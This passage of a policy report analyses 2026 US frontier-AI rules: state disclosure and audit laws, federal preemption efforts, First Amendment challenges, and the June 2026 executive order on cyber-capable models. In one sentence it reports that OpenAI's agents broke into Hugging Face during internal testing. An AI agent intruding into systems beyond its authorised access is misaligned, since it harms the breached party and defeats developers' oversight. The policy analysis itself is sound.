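New York opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026 (Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026)). A spokesperson would not explain how the state would act against companies that failed to register (The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026)). A week after the portal opened, the attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit (National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026)). Hochul also opened a research center at Binghamton University that will evaluate advanced systems and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks. The center gives the state some outside scrutiny of the frameworks, although the amended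 law does not require developers to undergo audits.

New York can also add to these duties more easily than California, which needs a new statute to do so. DIGIT can use regulations to require further reporting and publication, for instance on what a company must disclose after an incident, but this power seems to cover only disclosure. In September, Hochul said that the state was considering "kill switches" to isolate or shut down an out-of-control model (Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026)). She would almost certainly need a new statute for that, and it would bring back the kind of duty that Newsom vetoed in SB 1047.

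### Colorado keeps the notices

Colorado's 2024 law regulated AI systems according to their use. It covered "high-risk" systems, those that made or substantially influenced decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. A bank that used a small model to reject loan applications could have heavy duties, while the developer of the world's largest model had none unless someone intended the model for such decisions.

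Developers of these systems and businesses that used them had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The businesses also had to run a risk-management program and assess each system's impact. They had to tell people about the system, explain unfavorable decisions, and let people correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where feasible.

Governor Jared Polis signed the law in May 2024 but said he had reservations and urged legislators to improve it before it took effect in February 2026. They couldn't agree on how, and in August 2025 they moved the start date to the end of June 2026. In April 2026 xAI sued to block the law, and the US Justice Department joined the case on the company's side. Polis signed a replacement on May 14, about six weeks before the original would have taken effect.

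The replacement law cut the duty of reasonable care, the risk-management programs and the impact assessments. It kept notices to the people affected, explanations of unfavorable decisions, and the chance to correct data and ask for human review. For example, the law no longer requires a large property company that screens tenants with software to check in advance whether the software discriminates, but the company must explain a rejection afterwards. Most of what the new law requires is disclosure, though human review goes further.

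The lawsuits came after nearly two years of complaints from businesses and from Polis himself, so they probably sped up the change more than they caused it. The law's breadth was a bigger problem, as it was for the EU's high-risk rules, because it gave employers, lenders and landlords a reason to ask for relief. But breadth doesn't explain why New York lawmakers lightened the RAISE Act, which covered only a handful of developers.

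The governors of New York and Colorado each signed a heavy law while saying that it needed changes, which left time to replace it before companies had to comply. Neither case shows how a heavy duty fares once companies have built the teams and procedures to carry it out.

### Illinois adds an auditor

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. Its scope and substance are very similar to those of the California and New York laws, with the prominent exception of audits, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Most duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework, regularly send the state's emergency management agency summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, and report critical safety incidents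 to the agency and the attorney general within 72 hours (Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026)).

A large developer must also hire an independent third party to audit its compliance every year, which moves Illinois to grade 4. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit requirement as a significant step beyond the other two states' laws.

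The Illinois law requires auditors to assess whether a company complies with it, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). That duty seems narrower than deciding whether models are safe, which is the impression that news reports such as the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* can give. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. An auditor could ask for the test records and discover that the company had skipped a model. If the developer had made no such promise, the auditor might have nothing to report on the subject.

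An audit of this kind therefore does little about thin frameworks, the main weakness of SB 53, but it does help with enforcement. In California, the attorney general has to learn from published documents, whistleblowers or outsiders that a company has broken its promises. A competent, independent auditor who can see internal records is much more likely to notice.

*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, argued at a panel in December that lawmakers should first define what an AI audit measures and against which standards. At the same event, Doug Fiefia, the sponsor of Utah's bill, raised the conflict of interest that arises when companies choose and pay their own auditors. Financial auditing has never fully solved the same problem. Audits are still worthwhile, since even a limited outside check is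 better than a company's word, but both objections suggest that the quality of the first audits will vary.

In Illinois, the whistleblower protections and the duty to make disclosures to the state start on January 1, 2027, but the framework and audit duties for large developers start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The delay gives auditors time to prepare, but it also gives opponents time to seek changes, as Colorado's delays did, so it is too early to tell whether the audit duty will last.

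Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers will offer the same models in all of them. Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork. Both are partly right, since a company can write one framework for all three states but has to meet different deadlines and deal with different agencies. If it uses a single framework, the Illinois audit will check promises that also bind it in California and New York, so Illinois's heavier duty may strengthen the lighter laws in the other two states.

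Illinois enacted an audit requirement that legislators in California and New York had removed from their own bills. It may have passed because two large states had already settled the argument over disclosure, which left the audit as the main new demand. The Washington Examiner also calls the bill bipartisan. Public alarm over the Hugging Face breach can't explain the law's passage, because Pritzker signed it before the breach became known.

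### Utah's "unfixable" bill

Fiefia, a Republican who had worked at Google, introduced HB 286 in January 2026. The bill's text, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), closely follows SB 53. HB 286 applied to developers that had used at least 10^26 operations to train a model, and put nearly all its duties on those with at least $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers would have had to publish a safety plan and follow it, summarize their risk assessments before releasing a model, and report safety incidents within 15 days. The bill did not require models to meet any standard before release.

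Utah's bill went beyond SB 53 by requiring a child protection plan from any large developer whose chatbot had at least a million monthly users and was likely to attract minors. It also defined incidents more broadly, counting any theft of model weights, whether or not anyone was hurt, and any loss of control that showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. This broader definition would have given Utah a better argument than California or New York for requiring a report on the Hugging Face breach.

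A Utah House committee approved the bill 8–0 on January 27, with two members absent (Utah House of Representatives, 2026). On February 5 the House "circled" the bill, putting it on hold. A week later the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to the state Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable" (Axios, *White House pressures Utah lawmaker to kill AI transparency bill*, 2026). The House sent the bill back to its Rules Committee on March 3 and filed it with the failed bills on March 6, according to PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026).

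Two news accounts get this sequence wrong. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill died in the Senate, but it never reached that chamber. Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) places the letter a few days before the House put the bill on hold, but the letter came a week after the hold and so can't have caused it.

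White House pressure may still have defeated the bill. Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for* reports that officials spoke to Fiefia several times in the weeks around the letter and urged him to drop the bill. House Speaker Mike Schultz later said he understood the administration's concerns and that lawmakers would keep studying the bill. The White House most likely turned a pause in the bill's progress into a defeat, though some House members may have had doubts of their own.

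### Why being light did not help

Administration officials told Fiefia that no changes to the bill would be enough, according to Model Republic. Their one-page letter gave no legal reason for their opposition, Utah Public Radio reports. Senator Michael McKell, the bill's Senate sponsor, said the White House had raised national security concerns, but he did not explain them (KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026)). The child protection plan is unlikely to have been the obstacle, because Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws made an exception for child safety.

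The best argument for the White House's position is about the number of laws. Complying with one state's disclosure law costs a large developer very little, but complying with fifty, each with its own definitions and deadlines, could be a nuisance. Schruers makes a version of this argument when he calls for one national standard. Because the objection is to states making such rules at all, it hardly matters how light any single bill is. This position is coherent, but it was less persuasive against HB 286 than it might have been against a more original bill, since Fiefia had copied most of HB 286 from a law that the same companies already had to follow.

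| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | Utah HB 286 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 | No |
| Party controlling the state | Democratic | Democratic | Democratic | Republican |
| Outcome | In force | In force from January 2027 | In force in stages from January 2027 | Never passed |

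Within five months, Utah dropped a light bill and Illinois enacted a heavier one. Party control fits these outcomes much better than the weight of the duties, though four states are too few to prove much. Utah's HB 286 also had Republican support. A Republican wrote it, a Republican-led committee approved it without dissent, and Governor Spencer Cox, also a Republican, responded to the White House by saying that regulation should be left to the states. Party control seems to have mattered because Utah's legislative leaders belonged to the president's party and had reason to listen when his staff objected. Bores, by contrast, boasted that New York had defeated Trump's attempt to stop the RAISE Act.

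Light duties may well have helped HB 286 in committee, and they clearly helped SB 53 with companies and with Newsom. They reduce opposition from people who object to the burden, but do little to sway those who think a state should not impose the duties at all. Like SB 1047, HB 286 never became law, so it is evidence only about whether such bills are enacted.

The bill's defeat did Fiefia no obvious harm. In June he won a Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5% against Dan McCay, a sitting state senator who had welcomed the bill's failure (Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Wants to Stop States from Regulating AI*). He is now a senator-elect. Voters had other reasons to choose between the two men, so the result is weak evidence of support for the bill.

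Keith reports that Fiefia plans to reintroduce the bill next session. Congress may interfere, since the FRONTIER Act, a US House bill, would restrict state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Utah lawmakers are considering whether to make audits mandatory, which would make the new bill's duties heavier than those in the version the White House called unfixable.

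## Are disclosure laws harder to preempt or strike down?

White House pressure helped stop Utah's bill before it became law. Removing an enacted state law is harder because it takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. The Trump administration and its allies have pursued both routes since 2025, and as of November 2026 neither appears to have removed a frontier disclosure law. An intent to spare such laws was seldom the reason. Disclosure laws are also open to a constitutional challenge that testing duties mostly avoid, because the Constitution limits the government's power to make people speak.

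### Two failures in Congress

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most laws regulating AI for ten years. The bill did not exempt disclosure laws, and it listed documentation, along with design, performance and liability, among the requirements that states could not impose specifically on AI.

Senators turned the ban into a condition on federal broadband money, to fit the rules for budget bills, and then voted 99–1 on July 1 to remove it. The vote is poor evidence of what they thought about disclosure. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act was law yet, and the Republicans who turned against the ban worried mostly about other things. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, for example, wanted to protect children and musicians, whom her state's law shields from AI imitations. Because the ban covered nearly all state AI laws, disclosure laws benefited from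 the popularity of the others, an advantage they would lose under a narrower ban.

House Republican leaders tried again in late 2025 to attach preemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. They gave up in early December without publishing an agreed text, so it is unclear how it would have treated disclosure. There was less state regulation to preempt than talk of a patchwork suggested. Of the many state AI laws enacted in 2025, MultiState's *An Analysis of 2025 State AI Laws & Federal Preemption* (2025) counted only 26 with broad requirements for private companies.

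### What Executive Order 14365 does to disclosure

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, soon after the second attempt failed. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so this one directed federal agencies to identify state laws and find ways to challenge them. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), addresses disclosure in two places, both unfavorable to state disclosure laws.

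Section 4 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to publish an evaluation of "onerous" state AI laws. At a minimum, the evaluation had to identify laws that require models to alter truthful outputs, and laws that may compel companies "to disclose or report information" in a way that violates the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. Commerce could also list laws that require testing, audits or shutdown capabilities, but the order did not single those out. Disclosure laws that respect the Constitution fall outside the required list, but the administration still gave special attention to disclosure, one of the lightest kinds of duty.

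Section 6 told the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and broadcasting companies, to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. Trump gave this instruction less than eleven months after revoking Biden's reporting duty, which suggests that his administration objects less to disclosure than to states requiring it. It also points to a risk specific to light duties, which is that even a federal government that dislikes regulation can offer a light duty of its own in exchange for removing the states' versions.

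The order also directed two White House advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress that would exempt state laws on child safety, "AI compute and data center infrastructure", and the state's own use of AI. The list does not include transparency, although the advisers could add topics. The compute exemption does little to protect SB 53, because it covers infrastructure, not compute thresholds. The exemptions apply only to the proposed bill, so Commerce and the Justice Department could still target state laws on the exempt subjects.

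The signed order names only one state law, Colorado's. A draft that leaked in November also criticized California's new reporting law, SB 53. The removal of that passage may mean that someone in the White House thought Colorado's law made a better example, but it did not protect SB 53.

### Most of the threats did not arrive

Commerce missed its deadline of March 11, 2026. In June it still had not published the evaluation, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group with no obvious reason to embarrass the administration. Some online summaries describe a March list that named SB 53, but they appear to be wrong. In February, Representatives Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York, both Republicans, asked Commerce to include their own states' laws, the Colorado law and New York's RAISE Act, as S&P Global Market Intelligence (2026) reported.

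States with listed laws were to lose access to part of the money in the $42.45 billion federal broadband program (BEAD). About $21 billion remained in September, when *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) noted that future guidance would have to specify which states were ineligible because of their AI laws. *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reported that the guidance had still not appeared at the end of that month. New Hampshire, for example, was waiting to learn how it could use nearly $200 million. The delay affected states whether or not they regulated AI, so it did not specifically penalize those that had passed disclosure laws.

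The FCC's deadline was to run from the date Commerce published its list, so Commerce's delay also delayed the reporting standard. The FCC may also lack the power to impose such a standard. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for State AI Regulation* notes that in 2016 an appeals court overturned the agency's attempt to preempt two states' restrictions on city-run broadband networks. If the FCC could not override these state broadband laws, it would probably struggle to override state laws on AI safety frameworks.

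Only the Justice Department acted on time. On January 9, Attorney General Pam Bondi issued an internal memo creating a task force to challenge state AI laws, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*. The task force can sue, but it can't override state laws itself. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* (2026) contrasts it with airline deregulation, where Congress expressly forbade states to regulate prices, routes and services. Without such a statute, government lawyers have to persuade a judge that a state law is unlawful under existing law.

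The department does not appear to have sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act, but it joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado in April. According to the National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026), xAI argued, among many other objections, that Colorado's disclosure requirements compel speech. The department's own complaint alleged that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by making companies discriminate by race and sex. That argument does not obviously apply to a law about catastrophic risk.

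xAI also argued that Colorado was regulating business in other states and burdening interstate commerce too heavily. This could be used against SB 53, whose effects reach well beyond California, but here a light duty has a real advantage. Courts weigh the burden on commerce against the local benefit, and the cost of publishing a document that most large developers already publish is small. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a similar attack on California's rules for pork, which forced farmers in other states to change how they kept their pigs.

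### New federal rules

On March 20, 2026, the White House published a legislative framework setting out the rules it wanted Congress to enact in place of state laws. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026), a study from the Institute for Family Studies, reports that the administration defended the framework by warning of "woke" laws in Democratic states, including Colorado's law and New York's RAISE Act. The label fits the RAISE Act poorly, since that law concerns mass deaths and large-scale damage. At the time, the act still banned risky releases. But nothing suggests that the administration would have welcomed the lighter text that later replaced the ban, as it had just called Utah's very similar bill unfixable.

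Some of the president's allies distinguish between light and heavy rules. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, wants a federal framework to separate protections such as transparency and child safety from "Colorado-style ideological mandates". But supporting transparency does not necessarily mean supporting state transparency laws. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, a bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would have made large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks while barring states for three years from enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models. Such a ban could remove SB 53 and leave most chatbot laws in place, so frontier disclosure laws would lose the protection they had in 2025 from being grouped with popular laws.

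Congress had not passed any of this by November, when Democrats won both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports majorities of at least 259–173 in the House and 56–44 in the Senate. From January 2027, preemption of the state laws without a federal replacement looks unlikely.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, took a different approach, one that favors disclosure laws. Executive Order 14365 had directed the FTC to explain when federal law overrides state laws that make models alter truthful outputs. The agency proposed a policy statement on July 1, almost four months late. Mondaq's *AI* (2026), a monthly legal report, describes the policy as a warning that a company may be deceiving consumers if it steers a model's outputs without disclosing this, even to comply with state law. A law that requires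 only a safety framework does not make anyone change an output, but a law that made developers stop a model from explaining how to produce a nerve agent would, on a literal reading. The FTC's theory therefore threatens duties to reduce risk more than duties to report it, and it treats disclosure as part of how a company avoids deceiving consumers.

### Why the First Amendment bears on disclosure

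The First Amendment protects a right not to speak. A state that makes a developer test a model is regulating what the company does, but if it makes the company publish the results, the company can object that the state is compelling it to speak. Whether the objection succeeds depends largely on which test the court applies.

| Test | Speech it usually covers | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
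| *Zauderer* | Factual, uncontroversial information about a company's own products or services | A reasonable link to a legitimate interest, and no undue burden |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Other commercial speech | A substantial interest, and a rule reasonably fitted to it |
| Strict scrutiny | Noncommercial speech, including opinions on public questions | A compelling interest, and no less restrictive way to serve it |

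An Ohio lawyer advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they could still owe court costs. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio require him to add that fact. The same reasoning supports nutrition labels and many product warnings. But in 2018 the Court refused to apply the *Zauderer* test to California's requirement that pregnancy centers opposed to abortion post notices about state services, including abortion.

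The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, set another limit on disclosure laws in *X Corp. v. Bonta* in 2024. A California law required large social media companies to report twice a year on how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The social media company X sued. The state argued that the reports were factual descriptions of a company's existing policies, and a similar argument could be made for requiring AI developers to publish safety frameworks. The judges held that the reports forced companies to take positions on contested political questions. They applied strict scrutiny and found that this part of the law was probably unconstitutional, even though the law only required disclosure and set no moderation standard.

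The same court gave a more detailed guide on November 9, 2026, in a case about California's climate disclosure laws. The National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) describes a 2–1 decision that divided the laws according to what companies had to report:

- Reports of a company's own emissions, and those from the energy it buys, survived intermediate scrutiny because they contain facts relevant to its operations and investors.
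- Reports of emissions by suppliers and customers probably failed strict scrutiny, because they were too remote from the company's own business.
- Reports on climate-related financial risk probably failed as well, because they required predictions and subjective judgments about strategy and future operations.

These were rulings on temporary injunctions, and the companies could still ask for further review. One judge would have blocked the emissions reports too. He did not think a disclosure becomes commercial speech just because investors might find it useful.

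The ruling confirmed a suspension of the risk-report duty that was already in effect. The Climate Litigation Database's *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. Sanchez* records that the court suspended enforcement in November 2025, six weeks before the first reports were due.

### The challenge to AB 2013

California's AB 2013, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. It has no compute threshold. xAI sued three days before the law took effect. According to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the company argued under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments that the law compelled speech, destroyed the value of xAI's trade secrets, and was too vague to follow.

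A federal judge refused to block the law in March, criticizing xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* explains that the judge accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets, but found that xAI had not identified its own secrets precisely enough. The free speech claim came closer to succeeding. The judge treated the summaries as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny.

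xAI appealed, and the choice of test became the main issue for other AI laws. The company wants strict scrutiny, while California wants a more lenient test. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could endanger SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law. A ruling for xAI on trade secrets or vagueness would probably do less damage elsewhere. Even intermediate scrutiny, which California has survived so far, gives companies better grounds to sue than the lenient test would, and a suit can bring a long pause in enforcement.

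Defenders of AB 2013 present it as a product label. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, compare the summary to a list of ingredients and claim that courts have consistently rejected arguments like xAI's. The comparison is fair, but the claim about the courts is too strong, because X had won in the same appeals court two years earlier. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually defends speakers against the government, makes a more careful case in *Public needs greater transparency into how generative AI systems are built*. It argues that states should have substantial leeway to require accurate and useful information about commercial products.

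At the hearing on November 18, the judges seemed skeptical of xAI and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). Ten days later, the court had not published a decision (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). California will probably win, because a summary of datasets is mostly factual and concerns the company's own product, so it is more like an emissions figure than a forecast of climate risk.

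### How far the cases reach frontier laws

Even if courts uphold AB 2013, they could still strike down SB 53, because a safety framework contains much more judgment than a list of datasets. No court has applied these cases to a frontier AI law, but they suggest roughly the following.

| Duty | Who reads it | Content | Risk under the First Amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that a model exceeds a compute threshold | Agency | A number | Very low |
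| Critical safety incident report | Agency | Mostly facts | Low |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Agency | Facts and predictions | Low to moderate |
| Summary of training data | Public | Mostly facts | Moderate |
| Safety framework | Public | Procedures, predictions and opinions | Highest of these |

SB 53 requires a large developer to explain publicly how it assesses catastrophic risk and at what point a model's capabilities would become dangerous. Experts disagree about whether such catastrophes are likely. A company could argue, much as X did, that the state is making it take sides in a political dispute. It could also compare its framework to the climate-risk reports, since a business must predict rare and serious harm in both.

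California would have decent replies. The framework describes the company's own product and procedures, and the company chooses what to put in it, so a developer that thinks the risk is negligible can explain why. SB 53 also lets companies redact trade secrets, which weakens the kind of property claim that xAI brought. Preventing mass deaths is about as compelling an interest as a state can have. Under strict scrutiny, California would find it hardest to show that the public has to read the framework, when the company could file it privately with a regulator instead.

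A confidential report avoids much of this, but not all of it. In 2021 the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, the group that later fought Biden's reporting duty, persuaded the Supreme Court to strike down a California rule requiring charities to give the attorney general their donor lists. The state had promised confidentiality, but the attorney general's office had let some lists reach the internet. The Court based its decision on donors' freedom to associate, and an AI developer reporting a security failure has no comparable interest. Businesses routinely file confidential reports with agencies, and courts rarely see a free speech problem in them.

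States could therefore make their laws harder to strike down by moving more of the disclosure into private filings. But this would weaken political support for the laws, as the supporters of Biden's confidential reports found, because a framework that anyone can read gives journalists and watchdog groups a reason to care whether the law survives.

A rule that limits reports to facts, such as a compute figure, is easy to defend in court, but compute is a poor guide to danger. Copying another state's wording reduces the cost of complying with several laws, but also makes it easier for Congress to replace them with one federal standard.

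A disclosure law can be easier to challenge in court if it imposes no heavier duty. When a state requires a safety measure and a report to check it, the report looks like an ordinary part of regulating conduct. But if the law's main purpose is to inform the public, the state is regulating speech, and a judge has more reason to examine the law closely. SB 53 is somewhat protected because it also requires large developers to follow their frameworks. A law that only required them to publish a framework would be lighter but probably easier to attack under the First Amendment.

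## What has replaced the rescinded federal duty?

No federal law now requires AI developers to report what Biden's 2023 order made them report. The Trump administration has instead made two voluntary arrangements with developers: an executive order in June 2026 on models with advanced hacking capabilities, and an accord with six companies in September. A bill in the House of Representatives would make 10^26 operations a legal trigger again, but most of its duties are much heavier than those in Biden's order.

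### Why Trump signed an order he had turned down

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in the major operating systems and web browsers. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic gave access to the model only to a small group of trusted partners, such as big technology companies and banks. Officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a planned order about checking models before release, which an early draft would have made mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

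Trump was due to sign a later draft in May but called off the signing. He spoke of protecting the American lead over China, according to *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026). That draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before its release to other partners, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR Group. On June 2 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which allowed 30 days. BGR Group found only one other notable change, a requirement that the agencies in charge consult the Secretary of Commerce.

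The administration wanted an order because of Mythos. Trump probably signed it because the window was shortened, since the draft's three-month wait was the part most likely to slow American companies down. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all called the signed order an important step.

### How the order works

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", and the order contains no compute threshold.

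The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. The developer can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners.

The 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, which may come well before any public release. If a company plans to give a model to a group of banks on September 30, the government's access would start on August 31 at the earliest. The phrase "up to" sets a maximum but no minimum, so a company could offer access for a single weekend and still meet the order's terms. If the government's testers found something alarming, the order would give them no power to delay the release. Section 3(c) bars reading the section as authorizing mandatory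 licensing, preclearance or permits for new models.

Companies may still feel some pressure to take part. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute warned that a government role in choosing partners could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. He had some reason to worry, because shortly before Mythos appeared, the Defense Department had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred defense contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic had sued.

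### What the government learns now

The 2023 and 2026 orders collect quite different information.

| | 2023 order | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations, until Commerce set other conditions | Above a classified level of cyber capability |
| Taking part | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| Earliest stage | Plans to train | Development, if the company asks |
| Training plans and security of weights | Reported | Not requested |
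| Cyber capability | The company's own test results | The government's own tests |
| Biological weapons, influence and self-replication | The company's own test results | Not covered |
| Large computing clusters | Location and capacity reported | Not requested |

The government could learn considerably more about cyberattack risks under the new order. An agency that tests a model itself doesn't have to trust the developer's account, and the NSA knows more about hacking than most companies do. A capability threshold also avoids some of the problems with a compute threshold. It could cover a small, specialized hacking model trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations, the kind of model that worried Newsom when he vetoed SB 1047.

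The government learns less about everything else. Suppose a company trains a model with 1.4 × 10^26 operations that is poor at hacking but very good at designing biological viruses. Under the 2023 order, the company would have had to tell Commerce about the training plan and any tests for biological risk. Under the 2026 order, the model isn't covered, and the company has no reason to mention it. The government also loses its early warning, because a developer can't know before training how a model will score on a secret test.

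Officials would also learn little from a review tied to release about what a developer's models do in its own laboratory, unless the developer approached them earlier. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face during internal testing, before at least one of the models involved was released.

Mondaq's *New AI Executive Order Calls For Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) compares the framework to the voluntary commitments to test systems before release that the Biden White House obtained from leading developers in 2023. That seems a better comparison than section 4.2 of Biden's order, because the 2026 order replaced only the voluntary part of Biden's policy, not the compulsory part.

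### The framework stays secret

The agencies finished the framework by the August 1 deadline. Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it. It was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

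A day earlier, 28 organizations had asked Trump to release the framework. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold some portions. But they argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers, and that Congress needed to see it while writing its own rules. The signatories included Americans for Prosperity, whose sister foundation had led the campaign against Biden's reporting duty, as well as the Center for American Progress and Public Citizen.

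The letter also claimed that the framework included the power to deny or restrict public access to models. The published order gives the government no such power, so the claim is exaggerated unless the secret text goes further than the order allows. The complaint about secrecy is stronger, because outsiders can't ask for changes to a framework they haven't seen. Under Biden, Commerce kept companies' answers confidential but published its proposed rule, so trade associations could ask for changes.

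### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and six AI companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", according to the Indian outlet NDTV Profit, but no court can enforce it.

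The companies have promised to submit to outside audits, which are grade 4 on the scale of duties and heavier than anything California or New York requires of them. The White House had opposed Utah's bill even though it required no audits, which again suggests that the administration objects more to states imposing such duties than to the duties themselves.

A voluntary promise is also easy to abandon, since no repeal is needed and a signatory that dropped its auditor would risk only embarrassment and the president's displeasure.

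### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

The main attempt to write federal duties into a statute is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on June 4, 2026, two days after Trump signed his order. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that they argued a lasting policy had to come from both parties.

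The 269-page draft would have required audits of the leading developers every six months and frozen state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Trahan's office said the freeze would displace California's AB 2013, the training-data law that xAI has challenged in court, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

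The draft and its freeze drew several objections. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes a statement from the House Democrats' commission on AI, which judged the draft inadequate. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter". A safety group told Roll Call that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Broadband Breakfast reports that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote on June 16 that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize" the freeze in court.

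Obernolte and Trahan then introduced the larger plan's rules for frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on July 23. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats joined them as sponsors, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Jay Obernolte, 2026).

### Duties by size of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a bill that would cover any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. It sorts developers into tiers by their revenue and their spending on AI development over the previous three years. A developer must exceed both the revenue and spending thresholds to move up a tier, and each tier adds to the duties of the one below.

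| Tier | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a transparency report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish a safety framework and follow it; undergo a yearly compliance audit; register every year; send the government summaries of risks from internal use, normally every quarter |
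| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the company's safeguards are adequate |

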